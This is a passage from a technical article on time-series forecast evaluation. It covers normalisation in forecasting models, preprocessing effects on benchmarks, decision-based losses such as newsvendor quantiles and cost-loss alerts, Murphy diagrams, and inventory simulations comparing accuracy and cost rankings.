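| Moirai | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.47 | 1.30 | 3.00 |
| Chronos | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 11.31 |
| GTT | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 3.41 |
| LightGTS | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 3.60 | 19.82 |
| Average | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.79 | 9.38 |

All four models needed some form of normalisation. The evidence that RevIN is better than the alternatives is weaker. RevIN beat standardising each dataset by 0.04 on average, the results come from three test datasets, and Chronos did slightly better with other methods. Dividing by the mean absolute value did poorly on average, mostly because of its results with LightGTS.

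The researchers also had to decide whether to calculate the loss before or after reversing the normalisation. GTT trains on absolute errors and LightGTS on squared errors, and both losses give more weight to large series if calculated afterwards. LightGTS originally did this, but Ahmed and colleagues calculated its loss on normalised values instead, leaving out values more than 10 standard deviations from the window's mean, and report a significant gain in accuracy on unseen datasets. The problem does not arise for Moirai or Chronos. Moirai predicts a distribution, and reversing the normalisation only adds a constant to its loss. Chronos sorts normalised values into bins and learns to predict the right bin.

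RevIN divides by the standard deviation rather than the MASE scale, so even a loss on normalised values only approximates MASE. For a series that fluctuates randomly around a fixed mean, the average absolute change between steps is about 1.13 times the standard deviation. For a random walk over a window of 512 steps, it is only about 0.09 times the standard deviation, because the walk drifts far from its starting point. By the s/d formula above, relative to the steady series, a RevIN model trained on normalised absolute errors gives the random walk about a thirteenth of the weight that MASE with a lag of 1 would give it.

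### How much preprocessing decides

If normalisation matters this much, a benchmark may partly be comparing how models prepare their data. Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, published in October 2026, tested this on about 29,000 quarterly, weekly, daily and hourly series from M4. They combined 11 models with 16 ways of preparing the data, which made 5.1 million experiments. The 16 pipelines are all the combinations of four optional steps:

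- a Box–Cox transformation, which works much like a logarithm and evens out the size of fluctuations;
- seasonal differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous season;
- first differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous step;
- standard scaling, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

Six of the models already include such a step. For example, ARIMA takes differences, and the neural network PatchTST uses RevIN. The table shows the average MASE of each model. The last column uses the best of the 16 pipelines for each series, chosen in hindsight.

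| | No preparation | Standard scaling | Best single pipeline | Best pipeline per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Built-in preparation* | | | | |
| Theta | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1.41 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| Chronos-2, trained on synthetic data | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 1.38 |
| TimesNet | 2.65 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 1.32 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
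| *No built-in preparation* | | | | |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.16 | 1.24 |
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.27 | 1.48 |
| N-BEATS | 4.65 | 4.86 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| Simple neural network | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 | 1.13 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 5.51 | 2.25 | 1.14 |

On raw data, the worst model's MASE is 48 times the best model's. When each model uses its best single pipeline, MASE ranges only from 2.09 to 2.53, and the simple neural network, which was second to last on raw data, matches ARIMA and Theta. The models' best SMAPE results are also close together, between 9.2% and 10.3%.

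Padilha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the average gain per series over no preparation ranges from 27% for exponential smoothing to 87% for Informer. No user could obtain these gains, because that would require knowing in advance which pipeline will be best for each series. Picking the best of 16 results lowers the error even when the pipelines are equally good. If a model's MASE on a series were drawn independently and uniformly between 1 and 3 for each pipeline, the average would be 2 and the expected best of 16 would be 1.12, an apparent gain of 44%. This effect is largest for models whose results vary most between pipelines, so the column favours unstable models. The column for the best single pipeline is more reliable, because a choice based on 29,000 series depends much less on luck.

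The pipeline that combines first differencing with standard scaling has the lowest MASE, or ties for it, with six of the 11 models. Scaling a differenced series divides it by the standard deviation of its changes. If the changes are normally distributed, the MASE scale with a lag of 1 is always 0.8 times that standard deviation, so this pipeline comes closer than the others to dividing by the MASE scale. The equivalence would lead to good results here, but differencing also removes trends, which helps many models whatever the measure.

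The study fixed most of the models' settings in advance, so its rankings do not show how good the models are in general. For quarterly series, it gave N-BEATS only four quarters of history, whereas Oreshkin and colleagues gave it 16 to 56. Padilha and colleagues also left out yearly and monthly series, and series with additional information such as prices.

### What dividing by scale throws away

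A normalised model usually has no information about the absolute level of a series. For example, if occupancy in a 40-bed hospital ward rises from 34 to 39 over a week, RevIN makes the series identical to one that rose from 340 to 390. A model might extend both trends and forecast 41 patients for the ward, which is more than it can hold. RevIN also removes the position of zero, because it subtracts the mean. Chronos only divides by the mean absolute value, so a day without sales remains a zero.

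Training on a scale-free measure also discards the relative importance of the series. Oreshkin, Dudek and colleagues (2020), in *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting*, forecast monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries. They trained on a pinball version of MAPE, an idea they credit partly to Smyl, to correct forecasts that were too high or too low on average. Mean demand in their data ranges from 343 MWh in Montenegro to 43,702 MWh in Germany.

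A trader who buys power for customers in all 35 countries at similar prices would care far more about percentage errors in Germany than in Montenegro, because one percent of German demand is 437 MWh, which exceeds Montenegro's entire demand. A model that gave up some accuracy in Germany to halve its percentage error in Montenegro would have a better average score but cost the trader money.

This trader does not have to give up normalised inputs. Multiplying each series' training loss by its own divisor puts the errors back into MWh:

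d × |y/d − f/d| = |y − f|

Reversing the normalisation before calculating an absolute error has the same effect. For this trader, the bias towards large series that Ahmed and colleagues removed is the correct weighting. The developer could also weight each series by the price of its power, or train on the full cost of the decision. Scaling the data makes training easier, and the developer can still weight the series unequally in the loss.

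### Whether benchmarks favour normalised models

The algebra proves that a scale-normalised model can be trained on MASE exactly, or on SMAPE approximately, with an ordinary absolute error. The experiments also leave little doubt that normalisation improves MASE scores, but the evidence is mixed on whether scale-free benchmarks are why so many leading models use it.

Padilha and colleagues also report plain MAE, in the units of the data. On raw data, the six models with built-in preparation have MAEs between 503 and 592, and the other five between 570 and 3,834. So the models that prepare their own data also do better on a measure dominated by large series. This suggests that normalisation mainly helps models to learn, and that models would probably use it even if benchmarks added up errors in the units of the data. N-BEATS is another counterexample, since it beat Smyl's method on M4 without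 normalised inputs. Both methods used a training loss that ignores scale, so if M4 favoured anything, it was probably that.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with every series weighted equally and once with series weighted by units or money, and then compare the two versions on a scale-free measure and on one in units or money. Ahmed and colleagues varied the normalisation but scored every model only on MASE.

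There is better evidence that a benchmark's weights affect where developers put their effort. Smyl wrote that he concentrated on M4's yearly, quarterly and monthly series because they made up 95% of the data. On the remaining 5,000 series, his method had a worse OWA (0.920) than the entry that finished third overall (0.742). His daily and weekly forecasts later matched the best benchmarks, mainly because he tripled the smoothing parameters' learning rate.

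## Deriving the loss from the decision

Developers usually choose a training loss, and benchmark organisers a score, without knowing what anyone will do with the forecasts. A user who does know can work out the loss from the decision in four steps:

1. Name the action that depends on the forecast, such as how many loaves to bake or whether to grit the roads tonight.
2. Write down what each action costs under each outcome, compared with the action that would have been best in hindsight.
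3. Work out which action the user would take after seeing each forecast.
4. Charge the forecast with the cost of that action when the outcome arrives.

Gneiting puts this in general terms with a function L(a, o), the monetary or social cost of taking action a when the outcome is o. The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost under the user's predictive distribution. Adding an amount that depends only on the outcome does not change the best action, so users can leave out costs they would bear whatever they did.

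The third step matters because different forecasts can lead to the same action. For example, a shop that orders in boxes of 24 will order two boxes whether the forecast is 30 or 40 units.

### Stocking for one period

In the newsvendor problem, someone chooses how much to stock for one period before knowing the demand. Suppose a loaf costs a baker $1 to make and sells for $4, and unsold loaves go in the bin. The baker loses $3 in profit for each loaf too few and $1 for each loaf too many.

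If the baker already plans to bake a loaves, one more earns $3 when demand is above a and loses $1 when it is not. The extra loaf is worth baking as long as

3 × P(demand > a) > 1 × P(demand ≤ a)

With a shortage cost of u per unit and a leftover cost of o per unit, the condition becomes

P(demand ≤ a) < u / (u + o)

The baker should therefore bake the smallest number of loaves that has at least a u/(u + o) probability of covering demand. That number is the u/(u + o) quantile of demand. The ratio u/(u + o) is called the critical fractile, and for the baker it is 3/4.

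Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 loaves. The probability that demand is at most 70 is 0.6, and the probability that it is at most 80 is 0.8, so the rule gives 80. The expected costs agree:

| Loaves baked | Expected cost of leftovers | Expected cost of shortages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $2 | $36 | $38 |
| 70 | $6 | $18 | $24 |
| 80 | $12 | $6 | $18 |
| 90 | $20 | $0 | $20 |

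The newsvendor cost is also a pinball loss, apart from a constant factor:

cost = (u + o) × pinball loss at level u/(u + o)

If the baker makes 80 loaves and demand is 90, the pinball loss at level 0.75 is 0.75 × 10, or 7.5. Multiplying by 3 + 1 gives $30, the profit on ten missed sales. If demand is 60, the loss is 0.25 × 20, or 5, which gives $20 for the wasted loaves. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, choose their unit of money so that u and o add to 1, which makes the cost equal to the pinball loss.

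The baker's profit is $3 for each loaf demanded, minus this cost. With 80 loaves baked and 60 demanded, the profit is $180 − $20, or $160, which equals 60 sales at $4 minus 80 loaves at $1. The $3 per loaf demanded does not depend on how many loaves the baker makes, so lowering the pinball loss by a dollar's worth raises profit by a dollar.

A forecaster aiming for the lowest MASE would give the baker the median, 70, which costs $6 a day more than stocking 80. The difference grows as the costs become more unequal. If a leftover costs $1, a shortage costs $9, and demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units, stocking the median of the correct predictive distribution costs an average of $39.90 a day, while stocking its 90% quantile costs $17.50.

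Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, shows that quantiles are the best choice for a wider class of losses than those with constant costs per unit. For example, the thousandth unit may have half the shortage cost and half the leftover cost of the tenth. The ratio of the two costs is still the same for every unit, so the user would stock the same quantile.

### Adjusting an ordinary forecast, and the trouble with sales data

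A user who has only ordinary mean forecasts can still get close to this rule. Clive Granger studied such cases in 1969, and *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) summarises his results. One of his examples was a bank buying a computer to handle its accounts. If the bank overestimates its business, the computer is needlessly expensive, and if it underestimates, the computer is too small for the work. Granger saw no reason why the two errors should cost the same. He advised making the usual least-squares forecast and then adding a constant, chosen to minimise total cost on past data.

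If outcomes are normally distributed with a fixed spread, this recipe gives the best forecast. With costs of 9 and 1, the constant is 1.28 standard deviations. But when the spread changes over time, the adjustment must change with it, as Clements explains. For example, a shop whose sales are three times as variable in December needs three times the safety margin that month.

The newsvendor formula depends on demand, but most retail datasets record sales. M5, for example, scored forecasts of Walmart's unit sales. Suppose a shop stocks 10 units and 14 customers each want one. The shop records sales of 10, so a forecast of 10 has no error and a forecast of 14 has an error of 4, although stocking 14 would have earned more money. On such data, even a pinball loss at the right level gives better scores to forecasts that are too low.

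Kumar and Mouchtaki calculate how much a shop can lose by learning from sales data capped by its own stock. They measure the worst-case regret, which is the most that expected cost can exceed the cost of the best possible stock level, across all demand distributions. They apply this measure to the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for estimating a distribution from such data. With 50 past observations at limited stock, replacing one with an observation at a stock level high enough to show full demand reduces the worst-case regret by about 23.5%. Replacing five reduces it by about 61%. More data from limited stock helps little after a few tens of observations, because the sales contain no information about demand above the highest stock level.

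### Alerts at a threshold

Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting. Clements gives the example of a town deciding whether to grit its roads before a possible frost. Suppose gritting costs $2,000 and prevents $10,000 of damage if there is a frost. If the probability of frost is p, the expected cost is $10,000 × p without gritting and $2,000 with it, so the town should grit when p is above 20%. This threshold, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents, is the cost-loss ratio.

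Compared with perfect hindsight, gritting on a night without frost wastes $2,000, and failing to grit on a frosty night costs an extra $8,000. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the rule is to act when

p > F / (F + M)

Some alerts depend on a forecast quantity instead of a probability. A flood agency might issue a warning whenever the forecast river level is above 4 metres. Its loss for each day is

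F if the forecast is above 4 metres and the river is not

M if the river is above 4 metres and the forecast is not

and zero otherwise. The size of the forecast error doesn't matter. A forecast of 3.9 metres for a river that reaches 4.1 has the full cost of a miss, while a forecast of 1 metre for a river that reaches 3.9 costs nothing. MASE would rank these two forecasts the other way round.

The best forecast for this agency is the M/(F + M) quantile of the river level. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, that is the 80% quantile, which is above 4 metres exactly when the chance of a flood is more than 20%. With a median forecast, the agency would warn people only when a flood was more likely than not.

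A stocking decision is a collection of such alerts, one for each unit. Baking the 81st loaf is a bet that demand will be above 80. If the baker makes 80 loaves and demand is 90, loaves 81 to 90 are ten misses at $3 each, again $30 in total. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) prove the general version in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*. Adding up the alert losses over every possible threshold gives the pinball loss, and every loss for which a given quantile is the best forecast is a weighted sum of alert losses at that quantile level.

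They prove the same kind of result for forecasts of the mean, where the basic decision is an investment. Suppose an investor can pay a price θ for a share of a company's future profit y, and buys if the forecast of y is above θ. A wrong decision costs the gap between y and θ. Adding up these losses over all possible prices gives half the squared error. A low MSE therefore benefits someone who faces many investments at prices spread evenly over the range of the forecasts.

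### The economic case for judging forecasts by their value

Economists argued for evaluating forecasts this way long before the current benchmarks existed. Granger and Pesaran (1996) proposed in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation* that forecasts be judged by their average realised value to the decision maker. They observed in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* that meteorologists used the idea but that standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

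They also found that the Kuipers score, a purely statistical measure that meteorologists use for warnings, is proportional to the economic value of the forecasts if the cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the bad event. The score is the share of bad events that the forecaster warned about minus the share of uneventful periods with a false alarm.

Suppose there is a frost on 20% of nights, which matches the town's cost-loss ratio. The table compares two forecasters by the money that the town saves per night, relative to never gritting:

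| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frosts with a warning | 70% | 95% |
| Share of other nights with a false alarm | 10% | 40% |
| Kuipers score | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Saving if frost damage is $10,000 | $960 | $880 |
| Saving if frost damage is $40,000 | $5,160 | $6,580 |

When the loss is $10,000, the savings are proportional to the Kuipers scores. When the loss is $40,000, the cost-loss ratio falls to 5%, and B's extra warnings are worth far more than its false alarms cost. The Kuipers scores stay the same because they don't include costs.

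### The decisions for which mean MASE is the true cost

Suppose that a unit of error on series i costs cᵢ, whether the forecast is too high or too low. The total cost per period is then

c₁ × MAE₁ + … + cₘ × MAEₘ

Since mean MASE weights the error of each series by 1/sᵢ, where sᵢ is its scale, the two are proportional for all possible forecasts only if every cᵢ is the same constant divided by sᵢ. Mean MASE is therefore the true decision loss, apart from a constant factor, when four conditions hold:

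- The user acts on the forecast itself, for example by stocking exactly that number, and an action in one period or series does not affect the costs in another.
- The cost is proportional to the size of the error.
- Shortages and leftovers cost the same per unit.
- The cost of one unit of error is inversely proportional to the series' average past error under the naive forecast.

The fourth condition is the strangest. In the garden centre, the assumed cost ratio of 1,000 between lawnmowers and bulbs is of the same order as the price ratio, but the assumed costs also depend on the lag used for scaling. A different lag changes them even when the business stays the same.

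Some decisions may come close to meeting these assumptions. A delivery company might give each depot enough spare vans to cover its typical day-to-day change in parcels. A forecast error of that size would then cause roughly the same disruption at every depot, as MASE assumes. The cost would hardly be symmetric, though, because an idle van costs less than a van-load of late parcels. The scaled pinball loss can weight over- and under-forecasts differently, but it still relies on the other three assumptions.

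A ranking by mean MASE can be right even if the fourth condition fails. If the first three conditions hold and one model has a lower MAE than another on every series, that model is cheaper no matter how much a unit of error costs on each series. Large differences between models are therefore safer to act on than small ones that depend on a few series.

### An example with lubricant sales

In a 2006 article on intermittent demand in Foresight, Hyndman used the monthly sales of a lubricant that comes in large containers. The first 24 months served as history and the last 12 as the holdout. Customers bought the lubricant in only 11 of the 36 months, seven in the history and four in the holdout:

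| | Month | Containers sold |
|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 2 |
| | 4 | 1 |
| | 6 | 11 |
| | 11 | 2 |
| | 13 | 6 |
| | 14 | 3 |
| | 20 | 7 |
| Holdout | 28 | 3 |
| | 29 | 1 |
| | 32 | 1 |
| | 34 | 1 |

The absolute changes in the history add up to 58 over 23 steps, so the MASE scale is 2.52. Forecasting zero every month gives a MASE of 0.20, and forecasting the historical mean of 1.33 gives 0.44. These match the figures in Hyndman's table.

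Suppose a dealer restocks to the same level at the start of every month. Each container left at the end of the month costs the dealer 1, and each container that a customer buys elsewhere because the dealer has run out costs 9.

| Containers stocked | MASE | Leftovers over the year | Shortages over the year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 6 | 54 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 8 | 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
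| 6 | 2.18 | 66 | 0 | 66 |

Stocking zero containers has the best MASE but costs 54, while stocking 3 has five times the MASE and costs 30. Stocking zero causes 6 shortages and stocking 3 causes 30 leftovers, so the choice between them depends only on whether a shortage costs more than 5 leftovers.

However, knowing the right loss doesn't guarantee a good forecast. With costs of 9 and 1, the dealer should stock the 90% quantile of demand. The 90% quantile of the history is 6, because sales were at most 6 in 22 of the 24 months but at most 3 in only 21. Stocking 6 costs 66, more than stocking nothing. In hindsight, 1 container was the best stock for any cost ratio between 2 and 11. High quantiles are hard to estimate from 24 months of data, and sales were much lower in the holdout than in the history.

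These results depend heavily on a single month. If sales in the sixth month had been 1 instead of 11, the scale would be 38/23, or 1.65. The MASE would rise to 0.30 for a forecast of zero, 0.49 for the historical mean and 1.51 for 3 containers. The 90% quantile of the history would fall from 6 to 3, so a dealer who followed the newsvendor rule would pay 30 instead of 66. The costs of stocking 0 and 3 would not change, because they depend only on the holdout.

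### One distribution for many users

A point forecast suits only users with a particular cost ratio. A second dealer, who loses only 1 on a missed sale because customers come back the next month, should stock the median. Granger (1999) concludes in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* that forecasters generally need to provide the whole predictive distribution. Each user can then pick the quantile that fits their own costs, without telling the forecaster what those costs are.

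A benchmark can score such a forecast by averaging the pinball losses at several quantiles. Since each level corresponds to a cost ratio, this is an average over users with different costs. The nine levels in fev-bench correspond to these ratios:

| Quantile level | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage cost ÷ leftover cost | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 |

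Four of the nine levels are for users who lose more from a unit too many than from one too few. Few shops are in that position, but a wind farm that sells tomorrow's power in advance may be. If it promises too much, it has to buy the missing power at a high price, so it should promise a low quantile of its output.

Retailers commonly aim for service levels of 95% or 99%, meaning they want enough stock to meet all demand in that share of periods. In the newsvendor problem, these levels correspond to shortage costs of 19 and 99 times the leftover cost. The highest level in fev-bench corresponds to a shortage cost of 9 times the leftover cost.

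Errors in the quantiles above 90% can be expensive. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, each leftover unit costs $1, and each unit short costs $99. The best stock level is the 99% quantile, 123.3, which costs an average of $26.70. If a model estimates that quantile as 115, the average cost rises to $44.30, or 66% more.

Giving every level the same weight also assumes that u + o is the same for all users, because the newsvendor cost is (u + o) times the pinball loss. If the leftover cost were $1 for everyone instead, u + o would be $10 for the user at level 0.9, $2 at the median and $1.11 at level 0.1. The total cost would then give the 0.9 level five times the weight of the median.

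Ehm and colleagues show that the CRPS is a similar average over all quantile levels between 0 and 1 and all alert thresholds. It therefore includes the user who needs the 99% quantile, but levels above 0.95 make up only a twentieth of the range, and their pinball losses are usually small.

### Murphy diagrams

An average can also hide that one forecast is better for some users and another for others. Ehm and colleagues propose a plot that shows this, called the Murphy diagram. For forecasts of the probability of an event, such as frost, the horizontal axis is the cost-loss ratio from 0 to 1 and the vertical axis is the average loss of a user with that ratio. A town with a ratio of 0.2 can see from the plot which forecaster would have cost it less.

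For forecasts of a quantile or a mean, the horizontal axis is the threshold for action, in the units of the data. To draw the curve for an 80% quantile forecast of a river level, the user

1. picks a threshold, such as 4 metres;
2. charges 0.2 for each false alarm and 0.8 for each miss at that threshold, and averages over all days;
3. repeats this for the other thresholds.

The area under the curve is the average pinball loss. If one forecast's curve is never above another's, that forecast is at least as good under every loss for which the 80% quantile is the best forecast. On real data, the user only has to check the thresholds that equal one of the forecasts or outcomes, since the curves for quantile forecasts are flat between those thresholds.

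Ehm and colleagues applied this to several published comparisons. In one, two methods forecast the 90% quantile of wind speed two hours ahead, over 5,136 hours at a wind energy centre in the Pacific Northwest. The wind stayed below both forecasts about as often as it should, 89.7% and 90.9% of the time. But the more elaborate method's forecasts averaged 9.2 metres per second, against 9.7 for the simpler one, and its Murphy curve was lower, so users with different thresholds would make the same choice.

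For American inflation from 1982 to 2014, the curves crossed. The Survey of Professional Forecasters did better at low thresholds and a survey of consumers did better at high ones, possibly because consumers' forecasts were more accurate during the high inflation of the early years. The differences were within the margin of error at every threshold, so the 129 quarters of data do not show which survey was better at any of them.

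Crossing curves may be common. Ehm and colleagues compared ten people's forecasts of 21 yes-or-no events in an artificial dataset. One forecaster was at least as good as the other at every cost-loss ratio in only three of the 45 pairs. In the other 42, the ranking depended on the user's cost-loss ratio.

The econometrician Andrew Patton argues that users should announce the exact loss function in advance to avoid this ambiguity. Ehm and colleagues agree for cases where forecasters are paid for their results, but point out that a national weather service has many kinds of users, that costs may be unknown or confidential, and that some research seeks methods for general use. Granger also admitted that "real-world cost functions are rarely available".

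A benchmark such as fev-bench is in the same position as the weather service, but its organisers could not simply draw one Murphy diagram for its point forecasts. The thresholds have units, so the organisers would have to divide each threshold by the scale of its series, which brings back MASE's assumption about costs. For distributional forecasts, they could instead plot the scaled pinball loss against the quantile level. This would show how each model performs for users with different cost ratios, although the scales would still determine how much weight each series gets.

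## Checking accuracy rankings against inventory costs

Benchmark organisers rarely know what forecast errors cost, but researchers can calculate the costs a particular kind of user would have incurred with each method. Most of this work concerns inventory. Researchers apply the same ordering rule to several methods' forecasts of the same products, simulate stock levels using the demand that occurred, and add up the costs. If the methods with the lowest SMAPE or MASE also have the lowest costs, the accuracy ranking was a good guide, at least for that ordering rule.

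### Simulating an order-up-to policy

Most of these studies use an order-up-to policy. The shop checks its stock at regular intervals, the review period, and orders enough to bring its stock up to a fixed level, counting units already on the way. The lead time is the delay between order and delivery. If a shop orders every week and deliveries take two weeks, today's order arrives in two weeks and the next one in three. After today's order, the units in the shop and on the way therefore have to last three weeks. The level is

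level = forecast of demand over lead time and review period + safety stock

safety stock = z × standard deviation of past errors in that forecast

Here z depends on the share of periods in which the shop wants to have enough stock. If errors are normally distributed, z is 1.28 for a 90% target.

VN2, an inventory competition described in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), had weekly orders and a two-week lead time, like this shop. Each lost sale cost 1.0, and each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.2 to hold. The newsvendor rule gives a target of 1.0/1.2, or 83%, for which z is 0.97. Suppose the shop forecasts 20 units a week and its past errors on three-week totals have a standard deviation of 10. It orders up to 70 units, which is the three-week forecast of 60 plus a safety stock of about 10. With 30 units in the shop and 25 on the way, it orders 15.

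The simulator then reveals the week's demand. If customers want 26 units, 4 are left over and cost 0.8. If they want 35, the shop loses 5 sales, which cost 5. The simulator adds any delivery that has arrived, gets a new forecast from the method and repeats the process. Some simulators assume instead that customers wait for the next delivery, so shortages become a backlog.

An inventory simulation needs a new forecast for every order, but the original M competition entries contain forecasts from only a single origin. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney therefore reran the methods on the M3 data in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods* (2019). The ordering rule must also stay the same, so that only the forecasts can cause a difference. *FAME* (2026) follows this design to test a system that combines several forecasting models for a retailer. With the same policy, capacity limits and product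 availability, the system's forecasts led to 6.4% fewer simulated stockouts and 3.7% less overstock than the rule-based system already in production.

In the ideal case, accuracy determines cost exactly. If errors are normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ and the shop uses the right target, then

average cost per period = (shortage cost + holding cost) × φ(z) × σ

where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. With VN2's costs this is 1.2 × 0.25 × σ, or 3.0 a week when σ is 10, and cutting σ by a tenth cuts the cost by a tenth. Petropoulos and colleagues give this formula but note that their data meet neither condition. Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, likewise say that the relation between errors and inventory results is often not linear.

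Even in the ideal case, σ describes errors in the three-week total, while MASE averages the absolute errors of single weeks. A method that misses by 5, −5 and 5 units has the same MASE as one that misses by 5 units in the same direction every week, but its total is wrong by 5 units rather than 15.

### Monthly series from M3

Petropoulos and colleagues used the 334 monthly industry series from M3, each 96 to 144 months long. They used 11 methods to forecast the next 12 months from the first 36 months of each series, then added a month and repeated this to the end of the data. Lead times, including the review period, ranged from 1 to 12 months, and the service targets were 90%, 95% and 99%.

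Petropoulos and colleagues measured the cost of holding stock, the variance of the orders, and the share of months that ended with stock available. Order variance matters because a supplier who receives erratic orders needs spare capacity. Supply-chain researchers call it the bullwhip effect when orders vary more than demand. To get one score, they divided each outcome by its average over the methods, inverted the ratio for stock availability so that lower is better, and took the root mean square of the three ratios. A method that is average on all three outcomes has a score of 1.

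| | SMAPE | MASE | Inventory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPA | 11.3 | 0.832 | 0.930 |
| Theta | 11.9 | 0.862 | 0.952 |
| Average of ETS and AutoARIMA | 11.5 | 0.827 | 0.962 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 11.8 | 0.865 | 0.976 |
| Average of simple, Holt and damped | 12.2 | 0.884 | 0.980 |
| Damped trend | 12.1 | 0.883 | 0.986 |
| ETS | 11.8 | 0.851 | 0.991 |
| AutoARIMA | 12.2 | 0.880 | 1.004 |
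| Holt | 13.5 | 0.961 | 1.134 |
| Holt-Winters | 13.4 | 0.960 | 1.183 |
| Naive | 12.8 | 0.945 | 1.819 |

MAPA forecasts the monthly series and its two-monthly, quarterly and longer totals, then combines the results. ETS automatically selects an exponential smoothing model, and AutoARIMA automatically selects an ARIMA model. Holt's method adds a trend to exponential smoothing. The damped version lets the trend fade, and Holt-Winters adds a seasonal pattern.

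The accuracy ranking is a good guide to the inventory ranking here. The same three methods are at the bottom of every column, and MAPA is first or second in every column. The rank correlation with the inventory score, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is 0.78 for MASE and 0.83 for SMAPE. The clearest disagreement is ETS, which is third on MASE and seventh on inventory. Its MASE is 1.3% better than Theta's, but its inventory score is 4% worse. However, the seven methods between MAPA and the bottom three did not differ significantly on inventory, so their order is weak evidence of real differences.

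The inventory score depends heavily on order variance. If the safety stock is constant, each order equals the month's demand plus the change in the forecast for the whole lead time. When demand rises from 100 to 110, the naive forecast of the 12-month total rises by 120, so the company orders 230. If another method raises its monthly forecast by only 2, the company orders 134. With a 12-month lead time, the variance of these forecast changes was 88 times the variance of demand for the naive method and 11 times for MAPA. With average holding costs and service, the naive forecast would need an order variance 2.8 times the average to score 1.82.

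The results would differ for a company that doesn't mind erratic orders. When only holding cost and service were compared, MAPA was among the best methods at short lead times but only average at 12 months. Petropoulos and colleagues varied the weights of the three outcomes and found that the order of the methods hardly changed, but they gave every outcome a weight of at least 0.2.

Van Calster, Van den Bossche and colleagues (2020), in *Profit-oriented sales forecasting*, also found broad agreement on smooth monthly data, using a profit formula instead of a stock simulation. They compared 26 models on 35 series, of which 20 were Coca-Cola's sales of two product categories in ten countries. The others were public data on products such as beer, cars and petrol. For errors above 1%, the formula is

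profit = volume × margin × (1 − 0.015 × percentage error)

The formula appears to use forecast volume, because Van Calster and colleagues say that it favours slight over-forecasts. If so, when actual sales are 100 and the margin is 1, a forecast of 110 gives a profit of 93.5 and a forecast of 90 gives 76.5.

The same four models led on MAPE, RMSE (the square root of MSE), MASE and profit: two versions of seasonal ARIMA, Holt-Winters, and a model that separates the seasonal pattern from the rest. This last model was not significantly less accurate than the best model, but it made significantly less profit. The seasonal naive forecast ranked seventh on MAPE but twelfth on profit, perhaps because it repeats last year's figure, which is too low when sales are growing.

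Van Calster and colleagues report virtually identical rankings by MAPE, RMSE and MASE, but their procedure guarantees this. They ranked the models separately on each of 840 single-month forecasts and then averaged the ranks. For a single month, all three measures are the absolute error multiplied by a number that is the same for every model, so they must rank the models in the same order. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that they chose the margins of the public series at random. The agreement between accuracy and profit is also partly built in, since the profit formula's only penalty is a percentage error.

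The best forecasting method differed between the two studies. Holt-Winters ranked second of 26 on these sales series but second to last of 11 on the M3 inventory score.

### Daily retail sales from M5

In *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) simulated several versions of the order-up-to policy on the M5 data, including the costs of holding stock, ordering and lost sales. They found that accuracy matters more when the cost of holding a unit is similar to or higher than the cost of a lost sale. When a lost sale costs more, the most accurate method may not be the best choice, especially if review periods and lead times are short and demand is intermittent.

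The quantile that the shop stocks explains this pattern. It is the median, which MASE rewards, only when the two costs are equal. When a lost sale costs more, the shop needs a higher quantile, and a method may forecast the median well but that quantile badly. Scoring the whole distribution brings the accuracy and cost rankings closer, but they can still differ. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* that the forecast with the best CRPS may not have the lowest inventory cost, because the CRPS covers all quantiles and the shop uses only one.

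Lead time and intermittency matter because they affect the shape of the distribution. Suppose a product sells one unit on 30% of days, independently, and nothing on the others:

| Days the stock must cover | Mean | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The one-day forecast with the best MASE is zero, which is useless for ordering. Over 20 days, the highs and lows partly cancel, so the distribution of total demand is nearly symmetric, and a good forecast of its centre plus a safety stock gives a sensible order. Because shops order whole units, a more accurate forecast can also leave the order unchanged when the period is short. A shop with a 90% target, for example, stocks one unit whether the chance of a sale is 20% or 40%.

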